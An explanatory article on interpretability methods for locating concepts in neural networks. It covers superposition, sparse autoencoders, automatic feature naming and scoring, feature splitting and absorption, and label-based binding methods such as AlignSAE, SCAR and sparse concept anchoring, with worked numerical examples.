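# Anchoring concepts in autoencoders and transferring the results to transformer models

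## Features, autoencoders and transformers

Neural networks learn from data, and their builders do not choose where in the network each piece of knowledge is stored. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have mostly searched for this knowledge after training. A smaller body of work tries to give chosen concepts a known location, so that people can read, strengthen, weaken or remove them. A concept here is a category that people can name and label in data, such as "red" or "birth city". Much of this work uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their own input. It is still partly unclear how much of the work carries over to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

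The practical problem is location. Suppose a lab wants to remove one concept from a model, or to steer it, which means changing the model's internal numbers while it runs in order to change its output. The lab first has to know where the concept is. Fraser (2026), in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, takes the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Researchers may well find parts of a model that make it talk about the bridge more when they amplify them and less when they suppress them. They still don't know whether they have found all such parts. Fraser's project page for *SCA2*, the follow-up work on transformers, calls this a completeness problem: if training has scattered a concept over several redundant places, a search can miss some, and the concept survives in those. (Whether putting a concept somewhere on purpose solves this is less obvious than it sounds, since a copy could still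 form elsewhere.)

### Activations and directions

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, then transforms those numbers in stages. The list computed at one point for one input is called an activation. A list of n numbers is a vector in n-dimensional space, so an activation has a length and a direction. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The field's working assumption is that some directions represent concepts, so that the more an activation points along the direction for red, the more strongly red is present.

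Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Suppose the direction for red is (1, 0) and some colour, perhaps an orange, gives the activation (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The activation (4, 3) has the same similarity to red because it points the same way as (0.8, 0.6) and is only five times longer. Subtracting the part of (0.8, 0.6) that lies along (1, 0) takes out red and leaves (0, 0.6). The subtraction is simple, but it works only if the direction for red is correct.

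*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the assumption that concepts are directions into two claims. The first is that an activation breaks down into features, which are parts that people can understand separately. The second is that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The case for the second claim rests largely on how networks are built. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction, but not if it has a more complicated encoding. There are exceptions, such as hue, which runs in a circle and which Fraser therefore gives a plane instead of a single direction.

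Reading a concept and controlling it are different operations, even when both use directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". One can look for a direction along which the last activation predicts that the subject is plural, or for a vector that makes "are" more likely than "is" when added to the activation. The two need not coincide, though they sometimes do. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly released chat models, where a single direction both predicted whether the model would refuse a request and switched refusal on or off.

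### More concepts than dimensions

Language models seem to handle far more concepts than they have dimensions, so they would not be able to give each concept its own dimension, where it could be found by checking the dimensions one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many more features if small overlaps are allowed.

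Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, as a regular pentagon.

This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Levine calculates that if features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, reading feature 1 along its own direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees and comes from feature 2.

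A network can filter out some of that leakage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a similarity of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. But if all three features are equally strong, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active together.

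Overlap between features also makes removal messier. In the pentagon example, suppose everything along direction 1 is deleted. Feature 2, active alone and at full strength, falls from 1 to about 0.90 along its own direction (1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions). Feature 3, which sits 144 degrees from direction 1, falls to about 0.35 because it points largely the opposite way and the deletion removes that part too. Two dimensions is an extreme case, and overlaps in hundreds of dimensions can be far smaller, but the same arithmetic applies. This is why the field pays so much attention to selectivity, meaning how far an intervention affects the target concept and spares the rest.

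Looking at single neurons can be misleading. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons and their directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost. A neuron that responds to several things may therefore be a sign of superposition, or only of features that don't line up with individual neurons.

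### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its internals in terms of a residual stream. Each position starts with a vector for its token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information from one position's stream to another's. The layers between them, called MLPs, work on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

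Locating a concept in a transformer requires specifying a layer, a token position and a direction. In "The keys on the table ...", the plural enters at "keys", but the model predicts the verb at "table", so attention has to carry the information across. Deleting the plural at one position after one layer may not be enough, because attention may already have copied it to another position.

The numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary. If the whole residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect red on dimension 1 of an ordinary transformer, but that dimension is about as good a place for red as any other if training can be made to put it there.

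### Two kinds of autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into an internal code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a copy of the input. Training adjusts both to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Autoencoders are interesting because of the restriction on the code, not because of the copy they produce. The two kinds relevant here restrict the code in nearly opposite ways, but they are easy to confuse because the word "sparse" comes up in discussions of both.

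A bottleneck autoencoder passes its input through a few dimensions. The example that matters is the colour network of Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. It takes a colour as three numbers (red, green and blue), sends them through one or two small hidden layers to a code z of four or five numbers, scales that code to length 1, and decodes the result:

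z = f(x),  ẑ = z / ‖z‖,  y = g(ẑ)

Here f is the encoder, g is the decoder and y is the rebuilt colour. The main loss is ‖x − y‖², the squared difference between the input and rebuilt colours. Because every scaled code has length 1, the cosine similarity of two scaled codes is their dot product.

The bottleneck has four or five numbers, which is odd for an input of only three. It is narrower than the hidden layers, which have 10 or 16 units, and fixing the length of the code vector removes one degree of freedom, but in principle the code can still represent every colour. More importantly, the activations under study are the autoencoder's own, not those of a second model.

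A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, always involves a second model. Its input is an activation x from a transformer that has already finished training, the host transformer, and its code is normally much wider than that input. In a common form the equations are:

c = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖c‖₁

The encoder produces c, a long list of feature strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature strengths, plus a constant vector b_dec. The first part of the loss is reconstruction error. The second part, ‖c‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, so training favours representing each activation with only a few features. The number α controls the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and using few features.

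The three directions at 120 degrees form a tiny SAE if they serve as both encoder and decoder and the constants are zero. When the input is the first direction, the code is (1, 0, 0), which reconstructs the input exactly. When the input is the sum of the first two directions, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which reconstructs the input at half strength. Real SAEs are larger and have the same problem with features that occur together.

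Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, which were 512 and 1,024 numbers wide. They used one matrix for both encoder and decoder and held every feature direction at length 1. Without the length constraint, training can lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking the strengths in c and stretching the directions to compensate. SAEs have since become much larger. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million features for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, where roughly 12 million of the features ever activate. They warn against reading such figures as counts of what the host model represents, since an SAE's builders choose its width.

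The loss above has no term for human concepts or for what the host does with the activation afterwards. An SAE might recover the features the host uses, or it might, as Levine suggests, impose new coordinates that only make the activations easier to describe. Mathematicians can prove recovery when the true codes are exactly sparse and well spread out, but activations in real networks break those conditions because their features tend to occur together.

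The "sparse" in Sparse Concept Anchoring (SCA), Fraser and Wielopolski's method, refers to the few concepts they place and the few labels they need, which cover less than 0.1% of training examples per concept. It is unrelated to SAEs. Their colour network is a bottleneck autoencoder whose loss has no counterpart to the SAE's α ‖c‖₁ penalty. Some of the extra terms in the loss push particular entries of the code toward zero to control which concepts use which dimensions.

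### Naming, binding, anchoring, and two senses of transfer

Naming means attaching a description to an SAE feature after training. Binding means training an SAE with labels so that a reserved feature, called a slot, stands for a chosen concept. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-2 with six slots alongside 10,000 free features. Anchoring means adding a loss term during training so that a network represents a chosen concept along a direction fixed in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red to the direction (1, 0, 0, 0).

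Anchoring changes the network that holds the concept, unlike naming and binding, which leave the host transformer unchanged. This difference affects how much a tidy result proves. Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one match between concepts and slots comes from their training objective and does not necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organises the same information.

It also means that "transfer" covers two different questions. For naming and binding, the question is whether a feature transfers, meaning that changing a feature found or bound in an SAE has the expected effect on the host transformer. This can easily fail. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that in Google's Gemma 2 models, the features that track a pattern in the input are seldom the ones that push the output toward it, so a sensible name based on what activates a feature is a poor guide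 to how the feature affects the output.

Anchoring research tests whether a training method that worked in a small autoencoder also works in a transformer. The transformer trains with similar extra loss terms but uses no features from the colour autoencoder. A slot that reliably controls GPT-2 would be little evidence that SCA works in a transformer, and a well-anchored red would be little evidence that SAE features are trustworthy.

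In *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, Fraser (2026) plans to extend SCA from autoencoders to a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", and then to language models. In an update from around August 2026, he reported that the concept of red had settled in the intended position in the small transformer, with accuracy essentially unchanged. He had not yet tested the effect of removing it.

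## Naming a feature after training

Training an SAE produces a numbered list of unlabeled features. A feature fires on an input when its strength for that input is above zero. Before anyone can say that feature 31,164,353 stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, they have to look at the inputs it fires on and find a description that fits.

### Writing and checking a description

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in an SAE trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They named it using examples from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. A name based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, so they had Claude 3 Opus grade many of the feature's activations from 0 (the description is unrelated to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the part where the feature fires). They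 did the same for features they had named brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They picked all four because they looked easy to interpret, so the results are weak evidence about the millions of other features.

People can't read through examples for millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 short excerpts in which the feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and wrote a description. This costs about $200 per million features.

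A second model then scores the description, and there are several ways to do it:

- In detection, the scorer reads the description and decides which of a set of excerpts make the feature fire.
- In fuzzing, the excerpts come with tokens marked, and the scorer decides which markings are right.
- In simulation, an older and much more expensive method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token.
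- Embedding works like a search engine. The description is the query, and a good one retrieves the texts on which the feature fires.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. The first three follow human judgement, though fairly loosely. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, caution that a high simulation score may reflect the scorer's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description. When researchers first tried simulation on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions reached 0.8. SAE features scored higher than neurons in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

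The choice of examples also affects the name. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be clear but too narrow, while those based on examples of every strength can be too vague. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that when its descriptions predicted a feature would fire, they were right 85% of the time on average. But they caught only 64% of the cases where the feature did fire, missing weaker examples.

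### Starting from the concept

Someone who wants to remove the concept of horses from a model instead starts with the concept and has to find its features. They can easily search the feature descriptions for the word "horse", but any mistakes in the descriptions will carry over into the results.

Labelled data can also be used to name features. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for SDXL, a model that generates images. A segmentation program marks the part of each picture that shows the object. The method ranks SAE features by how much more they activate on that object than on others. It then looks for the smallest group of features that lets a simple classifier tell the object from the background with at least 95% of the accuracy it gets using every feature. This group may contain one feature or several dozen.

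Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used this kind of search to test SAEs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their concepts came from labels that people had already attached to photographs in two datasets. CUB has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

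First they binarize the activations, which means recording 1 if a feature fires on an image and 0 if it doesn't. That gives a column of ones and zeros for each feature, to compare with a similar column for each label. The comparison uses two quantities. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that land on images with the label. Recall is the share of labelled images on which the feature fires. The F1 score combines them:

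F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 images out of 1,000 show a bird with a striped breast, and feature A fires on 50 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Feature B fires on 48 of the same 50 images, and feature C fires on 40 of the striped birds that A misses and on 10 birds without stripes.

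| Feature or pair | Striped birds (of 100) | Other birds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 48 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A or B | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A or C | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One-to-one matching gives the concept its best single feature, A, and stops there. Many-to-one matching allows a group and counts the concept as present if any member fires. Simply taking the two best scorers would pair A with B, which adds nothing. Klotz and colleagues choose A first, remove the images it covers, and look for the best match to the 50 that remain. B now scores 0 and C scores 0.8, so C joins the group. The procedure ends when another feature would no longer raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches a size limit. (Their recommended version uses a variant of F1 that gives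 more weight to precision when choosing each feature.)

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, and the method of choosing each group made a large difference. In one type of SAE on COCO, with up to ten features per concept, the step-by-step procedure scored 0.34 with 256 features in the SAE and 0.40 with 2,048, while taking the ten best individual scorers gave 0.08 and 0.16. Each figure is the score minus that of an SAE with random weights, because a larger SAE offers more chances for a lucky match. In a test on the bird data that allowed up to 20 features per attribute, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. Every SAE still scored well below a simple classifier trained directly on the image model's output, so much of the information about these attributes was in that output but did not appear as SAE features.

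A feature can match a label well by coincidence. The four top images for one feature that matched "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one of them showed no ball. If balls and tennis courts usually appear together, it is hard to tell from the labels which of them the feature responds to.

To separate such cases, the team used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. If an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should start firing and those matched to "solid" should stop. The test score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one, so the maximum is 2. The editor only removed objects from the everyday scenes, so the maximum for those pairs is 1.

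SAEs with random weights scored close to zero, as they should. Among trained SAEs, the results on edited images sometimes conflicted with the label matches. For one common type of SAE, the match with bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs with better many-to-one matches did no better on the edits, and those with better one-to-one matches tended to do worse. The authors therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size.

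Klotz and colleagues also checked the features matched to attributes that nobody had edited. These features still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The team calls these rates low, but 21% seems high for a tool that is supposed to isolate one attribute. Some of the switching may come from imperfect edits. A blind recheck of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter rejected about a tenth of them.

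Labels also cause problems. Three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath. The features captured the colour but not its position. F1 counts this as an error, even though "orange" would have been a good name.

### What it could mean to have learned a concept

F1 puts two kinds of failure into one number. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, keep them apart. They treat a concept C as a set of inputs, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. They also allow a group of features, which counts as firing only when all its members fire. Write θ for the set of inputs on which the feature or group fires. There are then three things "learned" could mean, from weakest to strongest:

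- **Detection** requires θ to cover all of C, apart from inputs of zero probability. It may cover much else. (This has nothing to do with the scoring method of the same name.) A feature that fires on everything detects every concept.
- **Separation** requires θ to equal C within the data, so that the feature or group fires on every example of the concept and on nothing else.
- **Approximation** asks for a match across the whole activation space, including regions where the data has no examples. The total probability of the points on which θ and C disagree must be at most some small number ε.

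The third matters for unfamiliar inputs. A feature could separate striped birds from every other bird in a dataset and still fire on zebras.

Feature A in the example above fails even detection, because it misses half the striped birds. But "striped breast" is still an accurate name for it, since every bird it fires on has a striped breast. A feature that fired on all 100 striped birds and 300 others would pass detection, yet somebody reading its top examples might reasonably call it something else.

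A single feature in an SAE with ReLU can't isolate every concept, because it fires on one side of a flat boundary. If temperature runs along a line, one boundary can separate "hot" or "cold" from the rest, but not "lukewarm", which lies between them. Two features can isolate "lukewarm" together if one fires on everything warmer than cold and the other on everything cooler than hot. Zhang and colleagues made a two-dimensional version, with one cluster of points surrounded by others. The best single feature reached an F1 of 0.405 for the surrounded cluster, and seven features together reached 0.887.

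ReLU features combined in this way cannot separate some concepts from other inputs, however many features are used. A concept's convex hull is the smallest region that contains all its examples and every straight line between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of features can separate the concept exactly when no other input lies inside the hull or arbitrarily close to it. A concept that forms a ring around another one fails this condition. Even when the condition holds and suitable features exist, training may not find them.

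Their groups require every member to fire, whereas those of Klotz and colleagues require only one. Requiring every member raises precision by removing false alarms, while accepting any member raises recall by catching cases that a single feature misses. Both papers report that several features can match a concept better than one. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on photographs and restaurant reviews, a single feature was the best match for 12 of 15 concepts in a Top-K SAE, a type that keeps only the K strongest features for each input.

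Naming a feature and finding the best feature for a concept are therefore separate searches, and they can give different results. A feature may be among the best available for "tiger" and also fire on cars. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the results differ, using overlapping clusters of artificial data. They picked the best group of features for each concept, then found the concept that best described that group. When a concept's features also covered the whole of another concept, the group was best described by a concept other than the starting one about 80% of the time. This happened less than 5% of the time for concepts that lay inside another's region and covered no other concept completely.

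Language models show the same mismatch. The team used 36 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B to look for features that represent a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features matched their letter. The one for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "b near the start" describes it better. Testing can easily miss this kind of mismatch. A rule describing the b feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the task but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

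### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is one of two common faults in SAEs that explain many of the poor matches. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fired on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another on tokens that begin with a capital L. They detect splitting by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

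Splitting is fairly harmless if one knows about it. Both L features have sensible names, and together they recover the concept. Feature absorption causes more trouble because a general feature that otherwise looks right doesn't activate on some of its own examples. A more specific feature represents the general concept in those cases.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Another feature, for variants of "short", fired instead. To test whether this feature also represented the first letter, they compared its direction with that of a linear classifier trained to recognise an initial S. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much along the classifier's direction as the main S feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly,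 so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off sharply weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. Switching off only the part that did not lie along the classifier's direction had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features rebuild that activation with a total strength of 2. One feature that points halfway between them rebuilds it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so the autoencoder learns to use it and the S feature stops activating on "short".

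Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real language models, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature fires weakly.

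Zhang and colleagues doubt that absorption always comes from a strict hierarchy. In one SAE, the main S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with s, and a feature for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them. That feature also fires on "estanding", which doesn't begin with s. About half of the tokens on which absorbing features fire don't begin with the letter in question. In their view, absorption can also arise when the SAE's own categories overlap without one containing the other. The two accounts are compatible, since the toy experiment shows that a hierarchy is enough to cause absorption, and the Gemma results suggest that it can have other causes.

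Reading a feature's top examples will not reveal the inputs it misses, because the feature never fires on them. "Starts with S" would look like a good name however many of the feature's firings one read, but deleting the feature would not remove the concept for the word "short".

### When a feature fires and what it does

Templeton and colleagues set out two claims to establish for each feature, that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the name. A correct name from top examples, description scores or label matching supports the first claim. The edited photographs also test only when a feature fires, because the researchers changed the picture and measured the feature's response. Testing the second claim requires changing the feature and observing the model. One claim can hold without the other.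 For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it.

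## Binding a concept to a reserved slot in a sparse autoencoder

A search for a concept's feature can only succeed if the SAE has one. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on activations of the image model CLIP. An automatic naming tool matched each feature to the closest concept on a list. On a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, 96% were the closest match for at least one feature. The figures were 73% and 55% on two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the SAE. On a list of 20,000 common English words, the figure was 28%, though many of those words don't describe anything visible.

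Binding avoids the search, because the SAE's builders choose the concepts first and use labelled examples to tie each one to a reserved slot.

### The terms in AlignSAE's loss

Yang and colleagues released AlignSAE in December 2025 and later published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They first invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, on biographies of these people and questions about them, then froze it. For each question, they recorded the activation h at the last token before the answer begins. They trained a separate SAE for each layer.

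The concepts are the six attributes, not particular values such as Chicago. The "birth city" slot should fire whenever a question asks where somebody was born, whoever the person is and whatever the answer.

The SAE's code has 10,006 entries, made up of six slots and 10,000 free features:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) = [z_concept ; z_rest]

Five terms make up the loss in the main training stage:

loss = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_bind + 0.01 L_decor + 0.5 L_answer

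L_rec and L_sparse are the two terms of an ordinary SAE's loss, except that L_sparse here applies only to the free features. Without L_rec, the SAE could sort the questions correctly and discard the rest of the activation. L_sparse discourages it from spreading each activation over thousands of features.

L_bind is the term that uses the labels directly. A softmax turns the six slot strengths into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct slot:

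p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),  L_bind = −ln p_correct

Suppose a question is about a birth city. The birth-city slot has strength 3, the birth-date slot has strength 1 and the other four have strength 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and four 1s, which add up to 26.8. The correct slot has probability 20.1 / 26.8 = 0.75, so the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the birth-city and birth-date strengths are swapped, the probability falls to 0.10 and the loss rises to 2.29. If all six strengths are equal, the loss is 1.79.

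The softmax depends only on the differences between slots, so training has to lower the wrong slots' activations as well as raise the right one's. It also assumes that each input has exactly one of the six concepts. That is true of these questions but not of ordinary text, where one sentence can give both a person's employer and their birth city.

L_decor is the sum of the squared correlations between slots and free features. The free features help reconstruct the whole activation, so without this term they could keep a second copy of a concept that would survive if the slot were switched off. This protection is partial, because correlation only detects a copy that varies roughly linearly with the slot.

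L_answer is meant to make a slot carry information about the answer as well as label the attribute. For each attribute, a small extra network tries to predict the first token of the answer from the slot's strength, which is a single number. This seems to have worked poorly. In one run the term ended at 3.41, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 3%. A uniform guess among the 50 birth cities in the data would score 3.91. The slots seem to carry information about which attribute the question asks for, but little about the answer.

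The SAE first trains without labels for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and then trains on all five terms for another 500. Yang and colleagues compare this two-stage training to how developers train a language model on raw text and then adjust it to follow instructions.

### How well the slots match

Diagonal accuracy is the main measure of binding. For each attribute that a question can ask about, it takes the share of questions about that attribute for which the matching slot is the most active of the six, then averages these shares across attributes. In a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each slot, these shares lie on the diagonal. If five attributes always activate the right slot most strongly and the sixth does so 40% of the time, diagonal accuracy is (5 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.9. Chance is 1/6, or 0.167. The calculation excludes the free features, so a perfect score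 does not rule out copies of the concept among them.

Yang and colleagues found that the layer made a large difference:

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy, test questions | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Diagonal accuracy, unseen wording | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

The last token of every question is a question mark, and at layer 0 attention has added little information to it from the words that show what the question is about. This probably explains why the slots do so badly at that layer. Performance peaked around layer 6.

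The team tested unseen wording by, for example, training the SAE on "Where was X born?" and testing it on "What is X's birth city?" They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write freer questions, including one about the "calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival", but left these out of the main experiments because GPT-2 could not reliably answer many of them. The 0.912 figure therefore applies to new but still direct questions.

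Reconstruction error was about 1,100 times higher at layer 6 than at layer 0. Yang and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for a readable structure, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of binding from that of activation size. They measured the error on raw activations, which tend to get larger in later layers because the residual stream is a running sum. Comparing SAEs trained with and without labels at layer 6 would isolate the error that binding adds.

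They also removed three of the loss terms, one at a time:

| Loss terms | Diagonal accuracy, training wording | Diagonal accuracy, unseen wording |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| No binding term | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| No decorrelation term | 0.711 | 0.689 |
| No answer term | 0.177 | 0.172 |

Without the binding term, accuracy has to fall to chance, because nothing else assigns each attribute to a slot. More surprisingly, accuracy in the last row was close to chance even on the training wording, although the binding term was still there. If binding depends this much on a side task, it may be more fragile than the score of 1.000 suggests.

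Skipping the unsupervised first stage had almost no effect on binding. Diagonal accuracy on held-out questions was 0.970 without the first stage and 0.954 with it. But the free features were worse without it. Reconstruction error rose from 0.026 to 0.041, the sparsity loss became 13 times larger, and a measure of redundancy among the free features rose from about 5 to 158. Yang and colleagues introduced the first stage partly because training on everything at once can make binding unstable, but in this test it improved the free features rather than binding.

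The effective number of features per concept measures how widely an SAE spreads a concept across its features. It is the exponential of the entropy of each feature's share of the concept's total average activation. Four equally active features give a count of 4, and a single active feature gives 1. An unsupervised SAE used hundreds to thousands of features per concept at every layer, while AlignSAE used about one from the middle layers onward.

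This comparison is biased in favor of AlignSAE. AlignSAE's count covers only the six slots, so it could never exceed 6, whereas the unsupervised SAE's count is in the thousands and must cover its whole code. Features that fire on every question also raise the unsupervised count, even though they carry no information about the attribute. There is probably a real difference, but these numbers exaggerate it.

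### More relations

Yang and colleagues then tried a task in which GPT-2 has to follow two relations in a row. A typical question is "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" In the supporting text, Dominic reports to Avery and Gerald is a friend of Dominic, so the model should write "Dominic" and then "Gerald". The autoencoder has a slot for each of the 20 relations, plus 100,000 free features. The "reports to" slot should be most active when GPT-2 produces the first name, and the "friend of" slot when it produces the second. Diagonal accuracy was 100% at both steps, but changing a slot seldom changed the final answer as intended.

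The team also tracked binding as GPT-2 itself trained on this task. Diagonal accuracy at the first name was 38.4% after 10 epochs and 100% by epoch 40. GPT-2's accuracy on held-out questions rose later. Apparently the relation became easy to read from the activations before the model could use it to answer new questions.

A third trial used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts from the Freebase database, with at most 90 entities for each relation. Diagonal accuracy was 95.6%. The correct slot was the most active for 98.7% of training questions but for only 75.7% of questions with unseen wording or people, which is still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance. The two relations that did noticeably worse than the rest had only four and six entities to learn from.

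### Other ways to use labels

AlignSAE was not the first SAE with a reserved feature. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserved one feature in an SAE for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. They trained separate SAEs for toxicity, unsafe content and Shakespearean style. The SAE has 24,576 features, of which it keeps the 2,048 strongest for each token. An extra loss term treats the first feature as a yes-or-no classifier. If h₀ is its strength before the ReLU and y is the label, then

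p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h₀)),  loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A strength of 2 gives p = 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the text is toxic and 2.13 if it is harmless. Each token gets the label of the whole text, so even "the" counts as toxic in a toxic comment. Härle and colleagues expect these labeling errors to average out over many examples.

The SCAR paper tests the feature with decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no questions about feature strengths. To reach an F1 of 0.9, a tree using SCAR's features needed up to 98% fewer nodes than one using an unsupervised SAE's features. The toxicity feature also worked on a second dataset not used in training.

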